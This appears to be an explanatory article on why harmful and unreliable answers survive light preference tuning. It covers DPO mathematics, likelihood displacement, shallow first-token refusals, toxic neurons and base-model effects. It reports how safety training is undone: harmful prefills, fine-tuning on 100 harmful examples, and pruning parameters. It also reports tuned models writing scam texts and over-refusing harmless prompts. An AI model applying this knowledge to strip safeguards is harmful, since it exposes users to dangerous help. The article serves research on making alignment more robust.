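# Safety and reliability failures that remain in language models after light preference tuning

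## What is light preference tuning?

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. Developers first train the model on trillions of tokens of web pages, papers and code. This produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but has not been trained to act as an assistant. Turning it into an assistant takes further rounds of training, called post-training. Light preference tuning is post-training that teaches a model to favour better answers over worse ones, using little data, few stages or a narrow purpose. The term is loose, and there is no agreed threshold for how small the tuning must be to count as light.

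Models with light preference tuning usually follow instructions and keep a civil tone, but some still help with harmful requests or confidently state false things. Whether a round of training can remove such answers depends first on what it rewards.

### One request through four stages

Suppose somebody types: "The daily limit for this painkiller is 4,000 mg and each tablet holds 500 mg. How many tablets can I take in a day?" The answer is eight.

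A base model treats these sentences as the start of a document. The next line may be another exercise if the document is a schoolbook, or a stranger's guess if it is a forum thread. "Eight" is a likely continuation too, but training rewarded the model only for predicting the next token of the documents in its collection, not for truth. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes this phase for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which publishes every stage of their training. The base models saw up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text, then 100 billion that the team chose to strengthen maths, code and question answering, then 50 or 100 billion more to prepare them for long documents. The second batch deliberately contains instructions with answers, so "base" is already a slightly imprecise term.

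Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the model to reproduce example answers. A person or another model writes a good reply to the painkiller question, such as "Eight, spread over the day, and check that nothing else you take contains the same drug". Training then raises the probability of each token in that reply, treating the figure and the warning the same way. The data contains no bad answers. Olmo 3 Instruct, the family's model for everyday chat, had 2,152,112 prompts in its main SFT stage. Ettinger and colleagues replaced answers from older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with answers from GPT-4.1.

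Preference tuning trains a model to favour the better of two answers to the same prompt. The worse answer might give the wrong number, or give the right number but leave out a warning. For Olmo 3 Instruct's 259,922 preference prompts, the choice between answers was mostly automated rather than made by people. In one part of the data, the better answer is whatever a model with 32 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) wrote, and the worse one is whatever a model with 0.6 billion wrote. In another part, a GPT model judged several answers, and the one it rated lowest became the worse answer in the pair.

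The model learns more here from the contrast between the good and bad answers than from the good answer itself. Ettinger and colleagues took an early 7-billion-parameter reasoning model and gave it more SFT on the larger model's answers alone. Its average over ten benchmarks fell from 70.3 to 64.5. When they instead paired similar answers with the small model's and ran preference tuning, the average rose to 72.9. They openly treat the stage as a way to raise capability, so the name alone isn't enough to tell whether a preference stage taught a model any caution.

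In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own answers and a program checks them. Suppose the model answers the painkiller question four times and gets it right three times. Each right answer gets a reward of 1 and the wrong one gets 0, so the average is 0.75. Olmo 3's algorithm subtracts that average from each reward, so the right answers score +0.25 and become more likely, while the wrong one scores −0.75 and becomes less likely. If all four answers had been right, every difference would be zero, and the software would have dropped the group because the model could learn nothing from it. Including the warning about other medicines doesn't change the reward, because the program checks only the number.

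Olmo 3 Instruct's 171,950 prompts for this stage cover maths, code with test cases, instructions with constraints that a program can verify, and general chat. Programs can't check general chat in this way, so a judge model (a language model that scores another model's answers) gives each reply a score between 0 and 1. On MATH, a maths benchmark, the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model scored 65.1 after SFT, 79.6 after preference tuning and 87.3 at the end of training.

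### From human feedback to DPO

The older way to use preference pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) divides it into three phases. The first is SFT. In the second, people compare pairs of answers from the SFT model, and a second network, the reward model, learns to score the preferred answers higher. In the third, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm trains the language model to get high scores. A penalty keeps the language model close to the SFT model, because the reward model is accurate only on text like the text it learned from.

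To turn choices into scores, RLHF usually assumes the Bradley-Terry model. If one answer has reward r₁ and the other r₂, people prefer the first with probability σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). This probability is 50% when the rewards are equal and about 73% when the first answer's reward is higher by 1.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) gets rid of the separate reward model. In RLHF the preference data goes into the reward model, as *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains, while DPO trains the language model on that data directly. A piece of algebra makes this possible. Write π for the model in training and π_ref for the frozen copy it started from. RLHF looks for the π that maximises

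average reward − β × (distance of π from π_ref),

where the distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. This problem has an exact solution. For an answer y with reward r(y), the best model gives it the probability

π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Z is the number that makes all the probabilities add up to 1. Calculating it would mean summing over every possible answer, which is far too expensive. But the equation also runs backwards and gives the reward in terms of the model:

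r(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z.

Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards. Both answers reply to the same prompt, so they share the same Z, and it cancels. What remains is a loss, a number that training tries to make small, for each preference pair:

loss = −log σ(β[(log π(better) − log π_ref(better)) − (log π(worse) − log π_ref(worse))])

π(better) is the probability that the model in training gives to the whole better answer, token by token, given the prompt. π(worse) is the same for the worse answer. π_ref(better) and π_ref(worse) are the probabilities from the frozen copy, normally the SFT checkpoint (the model saved after SFT). "Log" is the natural logarithm. β is a positive number that sets how strongly the original objective holds the model near its starting point. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for one summarisation task. The explicit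 penalty no longer appears in the formula, but *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that it remains implicitly through π_ref. Training averages this loss over all the pairs.

For example, suppose β is 0.1 and the frozen copy gives the better painkiller answer a log probability of −40 and the worse one −38. (A forty-token answer has a log probability of about −40 if each token has a probability of 37%.) Before training, π and π_ref are the same model, so both brackets are zero. Since σ(0) is 0.5, the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69.

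Suppose that after some training the better answer is at −36 and the worse one is at −44. The better answer has moved by −36 − (−40) = +4, and the worse one by −44 − (−38) = −6. The difference between these shifts is 10, and multiplying it by β gives a reward margin of 1. The reward margin is how much more the model has shifted towards the better answer than towards the worse one, relative to its starting point. Since σ(1) is 0.73, the loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31, less than half its starting value.

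The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes. If the better answer had lost 5 and the worse one 15, the margin would still be 1 and the loss would still be 0.31.

Each pair's effect on a training step is also proportional to σ(−margin), which falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.27 once the margin reaches 1, so pairs that the model already orders well count for less. This weighting is essential. When Rafailov and colleagues raised the probability of better answers and lowered that of worse ones without it, the model they trained on summarisation ended up printing the word "when" over and over.

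DPO also needs little compute because the model does not have to generate answers during training, which partly explains why a small team with a public set of preference pairs can use it. The original experiments were narrower than its later use. They covered sentiment, summarisation and single-turn dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. For dialogue, an automatic judge compared pairs of replies for helpfulness, and the experiments did not set out to measure safety.

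### Four meanings of "light"

In January 2026, Arcee AI released Trinity-Large-Preview, a model with about 398 billion parameters, of which about 13 billion are active for each token. In the model card, the document released with the model, Arcee describes it as "lightly post-trained". The phrase could mean at least four things, and a real model may fit some of those meanings but not others.

"Light" could mean that the tuning used few examples. Arcee's card reports instruction tuning on 20 billion tokens after 17 trillion tokens of pretraining. That is only about 0.1% of the pretraining, but it is still a lot of data. For the sentiment experiment in the original DPO work, Rafailov and colleagues generated four completions for each of 25,000 openings of film reviews. Even at 1,000 tokens each, which is probably an overestimate, those completions total 100 million tokens, or 1/200 of Arcee's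 figure. A small project that calls its own tuning light may be using about that much data or far less.

A small number of preference pairs may be the right amount. Ettinger and colleagues found that scores on different tasks peak at different amounts of preference data and then decline, so they treated dataset size as a setting to adjust.

"Light" can also mean few training stages, which fits Trinity-Large-Preview better. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes one SFT stage followed by a short stage of reinforcement learning. Pretraining had taken most of the team's time on the cluster of 2,048 processors, and the report presents the model as a preliminary release with more extensive post-training to follow. Arcee AI later published a sibling with reasoning and agentic training, and the *Trinity-Large-Thinking* card still calls the Preview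 lightly post-trained. "Light" here seems to mean light compared with what the company had planned. That is sensible to tell users, but it gives them no threshold to apply to other developers' models.

Olmo 3 Instruct went through four training stages after the base model. The first was SFT on worked reasoning, which it shares with the family's reasoning model, and its own SFT, DPO and RLVR followed. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), an analysis of what the family cost to develop, reports that the shared stage improved maths and code without making answers longer. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, post-training took about 9 of the 56 days between the start of training and the evaluation of the finished checkpoint. After the launch in November 2025, the team resumed reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 processors, according to Ai2's *Olmo 3* announcement.

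The third possible meaning of "light", that the tuning included no safety examples, has little to do with the amount of data. A project could run DPO on only 5,000 pairs that all concern dangerous requests, or it could use millions of maths and code examples and include no refusals. The table below adds up the prompts that Ettinger and colleagues list under safety in the published data for Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter Instruct model.

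| Stage | Prompts or examples | Listed under safety | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on worked reasoning | 2,268,468 | 89,642 | 4.0% |
| Instruct SFT | 2,152,112 | 110,295 | 5.1% |
| DPO | 259,922 | 26,671 | 10.3% |
| Reinforcement learning | 171,950 | no such category | – |

So even for a model with four training stages, the last stage used prompts that nobody had chosen for safety, though some of the general chat prompts may involve safety.

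No such count is possible for Trinity-Large-Preview. Sirovatka and colleagues describe public instruction data, human-written prompts, synthetic instructions from stronger models, and many transcripts of a model editing and testing code. They mention no safety data, but the training data may still have included some. Public instruction sets often contain refusals, and when a stronger model declines a request, its refusal becomes another training example for the student model.

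Finally, "light" could mean that nobody tried hard to break the model before release. In adversarial testing, people or programs search for prompts that produce harmful or absurd answers. Strictly, this is separate from tuning, and a developer can do a lot or a little of it however heavily the model was tuned. For the Preview, Sirovatka and colleagues report five benchmarks of knowledge, science, factual recall and maths, but neither they nor the model card report any safety results. Ai2 publishes a safety score for Olmo 3 after each stage, which is more than many developers do, but a fixed set of test prompts is a weaker check than an opponent who adapts.

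It is unclear whether Trinity-Large-Preview had any preference tuning. Its developers name neither DPO nor preference pairs. In the reinforcement learning stage, they used verifiable rewards for tasks with an objective check, such as a required answer format, and a learned reward model for the rest. Reward models usually learn from preference pairs. If this one did, the Preview was preference-tuned through it, on an unknown fraction of its prompts. If it learned from something else, the Preview is lightly post-trained but not preference-tuned. Sirovatka and colleagues do not say what the reward model learned from, so an adjective on the model card is not enough to identify the training method.

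### Kinds of failure, and where they come from

The failures that remain after tuning are of two broad kinds. A safety failure is an answer that gives harmful help, such as telling a user how many tablets of a medicine would kill a person. A reliability failure is an answer that performs the task badly. For example, the model might give the maximum dose as twelve tablets when the label says eight, cite a leaflet that doesn't exist, or ignore an instruction to reply in one line.

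As a rough test, a failure is one of safety if a perfectly accurate and complete answer would make things worse, and one of reliability if such an answer would fix the problem. By this test, over-refusal, the refusal of a harmless request, is a reliability failure, even though it is often a side effect of safety training. The boundary is not sharp, since answering "twelve tablets" when the correct number is eight is an ordinary arithmetic slip that could also put someone in hospital. The distinction is still useful because the remedies differ. A checker that rewards the correct number helps with the arithmetic slip but not with a request for a lethal dose.

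Failures also differ in whether tuning introduced them or left them in place from the earlier checkpoint. Telling the two apart requires running the same prompts on the model before and after tuning, but for most models outsiders have only the final version. Ai2 releases the intermediate checkpoints of Olmo 3, so outsiders can make this comparison for both unsafe and wrong answers.

On PopQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model scored 16.5 after SFT and 20.7 after preference tuning. It missed 83.5% of the questions at the first checkpoint and 79.3% at the second, so it must have missed at least 62.8% at both, and preference tuning did not fix those failures. The final model, after reinforcement learning, scored 14.1, so at least 6.6% of all questions were new failures relative to the preference-tuned checkpoint. The scores alone don't show whether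 the model lost the facts or only stopped stating them.

Preference tuning can introduce faults of its own, such as the overlong answers documented in Olmo 3. Larger models tend to write longer answers, and judge models tend to rate long answers higher, so the preferred answer in a pair is often the longer one. A model trained on such pairs learns to write longer answers as well as better ones. Ettinger and colleagues saw answers grow considerably during preference tuning, so in the chat and multi-turn parts of the data they kept only pairs whose answers differed in length by at most 100 tokens. Shorter answers scored lower on some benchmarks, especially in maths, but they accepted this to make the model easier to use.

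## Why do failures survive it?

Preference tuning introduces the problem of overlong answers, but many unsafe answers are ones that the base model could already write and the tuned model still can. There are five main explanations for why these survive, and several can hold for the same model. The preference data may contain nothing about harmful requests. DPO may lower the probability of the answers it is meant to promote. Safety training may change little beyond the opening words of an answer. Tuning may bypass toxic behaviour but leave the mechanisms that produce it in place. The same tuning may also affect two base models differently.

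### What the preference pairs leave out

Zephyr-7B-β is a chat model that Hugging Face released in 2023 with its training data and training log. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) ran SFT on the base model Mistral 7B with about 200,000 dialogues, then ran DPO on UltraFeedback, a dataset of 64,000 prompts with four answers each. GPT-4 had scored the answers on criteria such as instruction-following, honesty and helpfulness. Each training pair consisted of the highest-scoring answer, treated as the better one, and a random pick from the other three. None of the criteria that Tunstall and colleagues name concerns whether the model should answer a request at all, and they state that their work does not address safety.

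If no preference pair contains a harmful request, refusing one does not lower the DPO loss, so any change in refusals is a side effect of training on other requests. When Tunstall and colleagues asked their models for a scam text message, the SFT model wrote one about a $50,000 sweepstake. The DPO model wrote one that offered a free iPhone and requested bank details, and added a note that the message was fake and for educational purposes. Tunstall and colleagues thought that adding harmful requests to the DPO stage would probably help.

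Training data can also make a model's behavior worse. GPT-3.5 wrote Zephyr's SFT dialogues, and an early version of the model tended to open answers with phrases like "I don't have personal experiences", even when asked how to clean a car. Zephyr's team filtered out such answers. Hugging Face's *Model Card for Zephyr 7B β* reports that removing the datasets' built-in alignment raised the model's chat score but made it likely to produce problematic text on request.

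If every refusal is filtered out of the training data, a prompt asking for a scam message is left only with answers that comply. The judge prefers the more convincing one, so training favours convincing scams over clumsy ones and never shows the model a refusal. It is unknown how much this affected Zephyr, because the team published no refusal rates from before and after the filtering.

Preference pairs about harmless topics can weaken refusals even if nobody removed anything from the data. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) ran SFT on an early checkpoint of OLMo-2-1B, a small model from Ai2, using 100,000 examples, some of which taught refusal. They then ran DPO on 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs. After SFT, the model refused 87.6% of harmful requests, averaged over three test sets. DPO lowered that rate by 37.8 points, to about 50%. Reinforcement learning also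 reduced refusals. The rate fell by 16.9 points in a close relative of this model trained to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers.

Those drops are probably due in large part to the checkpoint's limited pretraining, about 49 billion tokens. A checkpoint pretrained on about 4 trillion tokens still refused about 85% of the requests after the same kind of SFT and DPO, so DPO can't have lowered its refusal rate by more than about 15 percentage points.

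Adding harmful requests to the preference pairs, the obvious remedy, can make a model refuse less often than before. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found this in *Unintentional Unalignment* when they ran DPO on pairs made only from unsafe prompts, with refusals ranked above harmful answers.

### How the better answer becomes less likely

The DPO loss can fall even while both answers in a pair become less probable, as happened with Zephyr. Its log records the final model's average reward on pairs kept out of training as −4.52 for the better answers and −8.32 for the worse ones. The reward is β times the change in an answer's log probability since the start of DPO. Tunstall and colleagues set β to 0.1, so the log probability fell by an average of 45.2 for the better answers and 83.2 for the worse ones.

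The log also records the log probabilities, which can be used to check β. The better answers ended at −299.5 after falling by 45.2, which puts their starting point at −254.2. At step 100 they were at −253.8 with a reward of 0.04, which corresponds to a rise of 0.4. Subtracting that rise gives the same starting point.

A fall of 45.2 means that the exact wording of a typical better answer became about 4 × 10¹⁹ times less likely. If the answers were 300 tokens long (an assumed figure), each token became only about 14% less likely on average.

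The table converts the rewards at several points in the run. An epoch is one pass through the training pairs.

| Point in training | Change for better answers | Change for worse answers | Loss on training pairs | Loss on held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Step 400 (0.21 epochs) | −0.2 | −15.3 | 0.554 | 0.496 |
| Step 1,900 (0.98 epochs) | −5.3 | −19.6 | 0.497 | 0.529 |
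| Step 3,800 (1.96 epochs) | −18.7 | −42.4 | 0.135 | 0.602 |
| Step 5,800 (2.99 epochs) | −45.2 | −83.1 | 0.005 | 0.752 |

The finished model's held-out loss is 0.7496, which is worse than the 0.693 it had before any training. Yet its average margin is 3.80, and a pair with exactly that margin has a loss of only 0.02. The pairs that the model orders wrongly raise the average loss. When a pair's margin is far below zero, its loss is roughly the size of the margin, so a few confident mistakes can outweigh many correct pairs. Zephyr orders 78% of the held-out pairs correctly. Even if those pairs added nothing to the loss, an average loss of 3.4 on the other 22% would produce 0.75.

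Much of this is overfitting. The held-out loss was lowest at step 400, when the probability of the better answers had hardly changed and nearly all of the margin came from lowering the probability of the worse ones. Over the second and third epochs, the model learned the training pairs almost perfectly, while held-out answers of both kinds kept losing probability. Tunstall and colleagues noticed the overfitting but still trained for three epochs, because that gave the best score on MT-Bench, a chat benchmark that GPT-4 grades. So the loss of probability did not visibly harm helpfulness. They did not measure its effect on safety, and the log doesn't show which answers became more probable instead.

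Razin and colleagues studied which answers gain probability when a preferred answer loses it during training. They call this loss likelihood displacement, and describe it as benign if the answers that gain are about as good as the preferred one and catastrophic if they are much worse. Zephyr's displacement may well have been benign, since other models wrote the answers in UltraFeedback and Zephyr could have learned to give equally good ones in its own words.

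Their smallest experiments used a single prompt and one-token answers. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, but other spellings of "yes" became more likely, so the answer's meaning changed little. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose most.

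A language model chooses a token by computing an internal vector from the text so far and comparing it with a vector for each token in its vocabulary. The better the match, the more probable the token. For a one-token pair, DPO pushes the internal vector in the direction of the better token's vector minus the worse token's vector. Suppose the first number in each vector stands for agreement and the second for emphasis, with "No" at (−1, 0), "Never" at (−2, 1) and "Yes" at (1, 0). If "No" is the better token and "Never" the worse, the push is in the direction (1, −1). Its effect on each token is found by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results, which gives −3 for "Never", −1 for "No" and 1 for "Yes". "No" becomes more probable relative to "Never", as intended, but "Yes" becomes more probable relative to both, because the subtraction cancels the negativity the two words share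 and leaves a push toward agreement.

Longer answers bring in the internal vectors at every position. For these, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score, CHES. Let H₊ be the sum of the model's internal vectors over the better answer and H₋ the sum over the worse one. Then

CHES = H₊ · H₋ − H₊ · H₊,

where the dot is the same multiply-and-add operation. A higher score means that the model represents the two answers more alike. They ran DPO on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different scores. The higher a group's score, the further its better answers fell, and in groups with low scores the better answers became more likely. Counting the textual edits between two answers, an earlier suggestion, did not predict the fall. Displacement is therefore not an unavoidable result of DPO, and the choice of pairs has a lot of influence on it.

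This explains the experiment that backfired. Razin and colleagues had each model write two answers to every unsafe prompt. Both models already refused most of these requests, so both answers were refusals for over 70% of the prompts. A reward model then ranked one refusal above the other. Training on such pairs resembles training on "No" and "Never". On the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. Refusals fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts.

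Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised refusals instead, so a small set of distinct pairs did better than the full set. Human-labeled pairs built from the answers of many different models caused no displacement either. The danger is greatest for a developer who improves a fairly safe model using pairs sampled from the model itself, a common and cheap method.

Once a better answer starts losing probability during training, it tends to keep losing it. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) reports that 99.63% of the better answers that lost probability in the first epoch continued to lose it in each of the next three. With a modified loss function, only 4.21% did.

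Another repair adds an SFT term to the DPO loss, which directly trains the model to keep the better answer likely. In the refusal experiment this term prevented the drop, though it raised refusals less than filtering did. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (Yuan, 2026) tracked a 4-billion-parameter model through training with such a term. The better answers stayed close to their starting probability, and over 96% of the margin came from making the worse ones less likely. The model still lost 30 points of accuracy on a five-label classification task that no preference pair covered, so keeping the better answer likely evidently doesn't protect all of the model's other abilities. Yuan did not train a comparison model without the term or test any safety tasks.

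Displacement may harm reliability too. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) summarises several earlier studies which found that DPO tends to worsen maths and reasoning, where few answers are correct and lost probability can easily shift to wrong ones. But Olmo 3 Instruct got much better at maths in its preference stage.

### Safety in the first few tokens

The log probability of an answer is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities, and the DPO loss doesn't depend on where in the answer a change occurs. Lowering the log probability of a harmful answer's first token by 10 has the same effect on the margin as lowering that of each of 100 tokens by 0.1. Either change makes the whole answer far less likely. But if only the first token's probability changed, anyone who can get the model past that token will get the rest of the answer.

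In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued that safety training in general had taken this shortcut. They gave 330 harmful instructions to Llama-2-7B-Chat and an early Gemma model, both of which had been through much heavier safety training than Zephyr, and used GPT-4 to judge the answers. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

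Two base models with no safety training rarely gave harmful answers when their responses were made to start with an apology. The Llama-2 base model normally gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, but the rate fell to 2.1% when its answer had to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". The same opening reduced the Gemma base model's rate from 85.4% to 1.0%. A base model has seen plenty of text in which a refusal follows an apology, so it continues the pattern. Safety training could therefore get most of its effect by making a few opening words more likely.

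Qi and colleagues compared the chat and base models' predictions at each token of prewritten harmful answers. The predictions differed much more over the first few tokens than later. The researchers also gave Llama-2-7B-Chat the opening tokens of a harmful answer and let it continue. It produced harmful text in 42.1% of cases when given 5 tokens and in 57.0% when given 40.

Any two models' predictions might agree more as a harmful answer gets longer, because the words already written narrow down what can plausibly come next. The continuations are stronger evidence than the comparison of predictions, because they record what the chat model does after a harmful start. The same study also fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 examples in which an answer starts harmfully and then breaks off into a refusal, mixed with ordinary instructions to preserve its other behaviour. The rate of harmful continuations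 fell from 42.1% to 2.8% after a 5-token harmful start, and from 57.0% to 4.5% after a 40-token one. The model's win rate on a general helpfulness benchmark fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%.

Ordinary safety data contains almost nothing like those 256 examples. People who write answers for a model to learn from don't begin with instructions for a crime and then apologise. Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own answers, and a model that nearly always opens with a refusal almost never produces a bad start that it could learn to recover from.

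The shortcut also helps explain why safety training is easy to undo. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples. The share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps and to 87.9% after six. The model's predictions for the first few tokens changed most. When they penalised changes to its predictions for the first five tokens, full fine-tuning on the same examples produced 4.6% harmful answers, compared with 88.9% without the penalty.

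All these percentages describe models from 2023 and 2024, and developers may have trained later ones differently. The newer experiment by Lu and colleagues supports the general idea indirectly. Late in pretraining, some of their models were trained on a large amount of text full of refusal phrases, and others on discussions of why particular answers were unsafe. The refusal phrases gave little consistent protection against DPO, while the discussions gave more. A refusal that is only a stock opening may be easy to lose, which would explain the difference, but Lu and colleagues treat this link as a conjecture. They measured only how often certain words occurred in the training text, and did not test how deep into an answer the resulting refusals went.

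### Bypassing toxic behaviour

While Qi and colleagues looked at a model's outputs, other researchers have studied what DPO changes inside the model. They usually test for toxicity (insults, slurs and obscenity) because it is easy to score automatically.

Each layer of a language model contains thousands of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its own vector by its activation, a number that depends on the text, and adds the result to the model's internal state. Some of these vectors point towards swear words and slurs. Lee and colleagues proposed in 2024 that DPO reduces toxicity mainly by lowering the activation of a few neurons with such vectors. On this account, toxic behaviour survives tuning because the vectors stay in the model, which only uses them less.

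Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee, tested this on four models, from GPT-2 Medium to Llama-3.1-8B, in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024). They took each model from before DPO, set the activations of its toxic neurons to their post-DPO values, and changed nothing else. If DPO reduces toxicity mainly through those neurons, this should reproduce most of the drop.

Changing the 256 neurons most closely aligned with toxicity reproduced only a small part of DPO's effect. In GPT-2 Medium, DPO lowered the average toxicity score from 0.545 to 0.210, while changing those neurons lowered it to 0.465, or 24% of the full effect. The share was 16.5% in Mistral-7B, about 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.5% in Gemma-2-2B. When only neurons whose vectors map to recognisably toxic words were counted, the share was under 2% in all three newer models.

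The rest of the effect comes from small shifts spread over all the neurons. Between 52% and 58% of them moved in the direction that reduces toxicity and the others moved against it, so the net effect was modest. A neuron helps if its vector points towards toxicity and its activation falls, or if its vector points away from toxicity and its activation rises. Yang and colleagues divided each of these two kinds by whether the activation started above or below zero, then copied over the activations of all four groups. In GPT-2 Medium and Mistral-7B, toxicity fell further than under DPO itself, while in the other two models it fell 85% to 94% as far. One likely reason for the larger drops is that they left out the neurons that DPO had moved the other way. A measure of general text quality also dropped slightly more than it did under DPO.

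The revision changes where the effect happens, but the bypass idea still largely holds. The neurons' vectors hardly changed direction in any of the models. Their cosine similarity before and after DPO was 0.99, where 1 means no change, so the models still contain what they need to produce toxic text. But a developer can't make these models safe by deleting a few bad neurons.

These experiments provide less evidence about whether a model will give dangerous help. Yang and colleagues tuned the models on pairs of toxic and non-toxic text, then gave them the beginnings of sentences known to prompt toxic continuations. A polite and accurate guide to poisoning somebody would get a low toxicity score. Refusal may also be stored differently. Yang and colleagues cite Wei and colleagues (2024), who undid a model's safety training by removing just 3% of its parameters, chosen for that purpose.

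### The same tuning on different base models

If tuning makes small adjustments to what is already in a model, its effect should depend on the base model. Comparing released models can't show whether it does, because they differ in both pretraining and tuning. Lu and colleagues varied only the last part of pretraining in their main experiment.

Six copies of the OLMo-2-1B checkpoint were each trained on another 500 million tokens from a different source. One copy got ordinary web text. Another got safety text, which consisted of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers, and critiques or revisions of those drafts. The sources for the other four were differently filtered web text, writing about norms and values, mathematical text, and synthetic educational text. All six then went through the same SFT and DPO, with three runs of each.

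After SFT, the web copy refused 89.5% of harmful requests and the safety copy 88.2%, and their scores for following instructions and general ability were also close. DPO then lowered the refusal rate by 32.2 points for the web copy and 24.0 for the safety copy, so the safety copy ended about 7 points higher. Their losses differed most on XSTest-unsafe, a set of 200 unsafe prompts, where the web copy lost 51.9 points and the safety copy 35.7. Of the other sources, only the synthetic educational text clearly protected against these losses, and its effect varied across the test sets.

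The order of the training text also mattered. Lu and colleagues trained two more copies on the same safety text and filtered web text, but in opposite orders. The average loss was 20.9 points for the copy that got the safety text last and 35.9 for the copy that got it first. The main result also held in a second 1-billion-parameter model, Pythia, where the web copy lost 25.3 points after DPO and the safety copy lost 10.5. It held again when they replaced DPO with reinforcement learning on arithmetic.

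Developers can't tell from a model's behaviour after SFT how well its refusals will survive the next stage. This is a problem for anyone who lightly tunes another company's base model, because the company may not have published what data the model was trained on last.

The safety text mostly preserved a general readiness to refuse. The safety copy also refused more harmless requests, and a separate classifier that checked whether the answers were actually harmful found at most a weak difference between the two copies.

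The protection also faded as the extra text became a smaller part of the model's training. The benefit was 9.1 points when the 500 million tokens came after 49 billion, 3.0 points after 504 billion, with large differences between runs, and 0.5 points after 4 trillion. Commercial models have read trillions of tokens, but their final stages are larger too. For Olmo 3, the last stage of pretraining was about 1% to 2% of everything before it, close to the proportion at which Lu and colleagues saw the biggest effect. They tested only 1-billion-parameter models, so it is unclear whether a final stage of that size would protect refusals in a much larger model.

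### Is alignment superficial?

Several of these findings recall the superficial alignment hypothesis, proposed in LIMA (Zhou et al., 2023). It holds that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people. LIMA fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples and got a surprisingly good assistant. If the hypothesis is right, light tuning is enough to produce a pleasant assistant, but it leaves all of the base model's harmful knowledge accessible.

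The evidence on opening tokens fits the hypothesis best, and Qi and colleagues make the connection themselves. A base model becomes nearly harmless when its response is started with an apology, so it could already refuse, and safety training mostly made refusal more likely. The toxicity studies partly fit. DPO barely changed the neurons' vectors, as the hypothesis would predict, but it adjusted activations throughout the network, so the change is superficial only in that it is small.

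The final-window experiment supports the emphasis on pretraining, but it is harder to reconcile with the idea that alignment is just a choice of style. Two copies with the same style after SFT responded differently to the same DPO, so they must have differed in some way that their answers didn't show. The fall in likelihood can push a model from refusing to complying, but the model could already do both, so this is compatible with the hypothesis but isn't evidence for it. Gaps in coverage would cause failures however deep alignment went.

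One objection to the hypothesis is that post-training can raise ability by a lot. Olmo 3 Instruct's large gain in maths after SFT looks like more than a change of style. But pretraining may have already supplied the skill, and later training may only have made the model use it reliably. Benchmark scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. The same model's score for recalling facts ended slightly lower than it was after SFT, so the case against the hypothesis is weaker for knowledge than for reasoning.

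A second objection applies more directly to safety. Qi and colleagues used 256 unusual examples to make refusals reach much further into an answer, so the shallowness they found came at least partly from the data that developers normally use, not from a fixed limit on what alignment can do. However, fine-tuning on harmful examples could still break the deeper training.

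## How much does safety training help, and does the gain last?

A few hundred examples of refusal can make a model much safer. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023), Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train LLaMA 7B, a base model from Meta, on 20,000 general instructions plus between 100 and 2,000 dangerous requests. GPT-3.5 wrote the replies to the dangerous requests, and most of the replies were refusals.

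Without added safety examples, 44 of the first 50 answers to a set of malicious instructions were unsafe. Adding 500 to 1,000 safety examples, or 2.4% to 4.8% of the training mix, made the answers much less harmful, according to a model Bianchi and colleagues trained to score harm. Scores on three general benchmarks changed by less than one point.

Adding safety examples phrased as questions, such as "How do I break into a house?", gave less protection against harmful instructions than adding the same requests phrased as instructions. Even the model trained without safety examples usually disagreed with a hateful claim when asked for its opinion, but it would argue for the same claim when instructed to.

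Too many safety examples caused over-refusal. A model trained on "shoot" mainly in requests it should refuse may also refuse a harmless question like "Where can I shoot a photo?" Bianchi and colleagues tested for this with 50 harmless prompts from XSTest, a test of over-refusal. After training with 2,000 safety examples, the model gave needlessly cautious answers to more than half of the prompts. The researchers suspected that the training data had too few harmless requests that sound dangerous.

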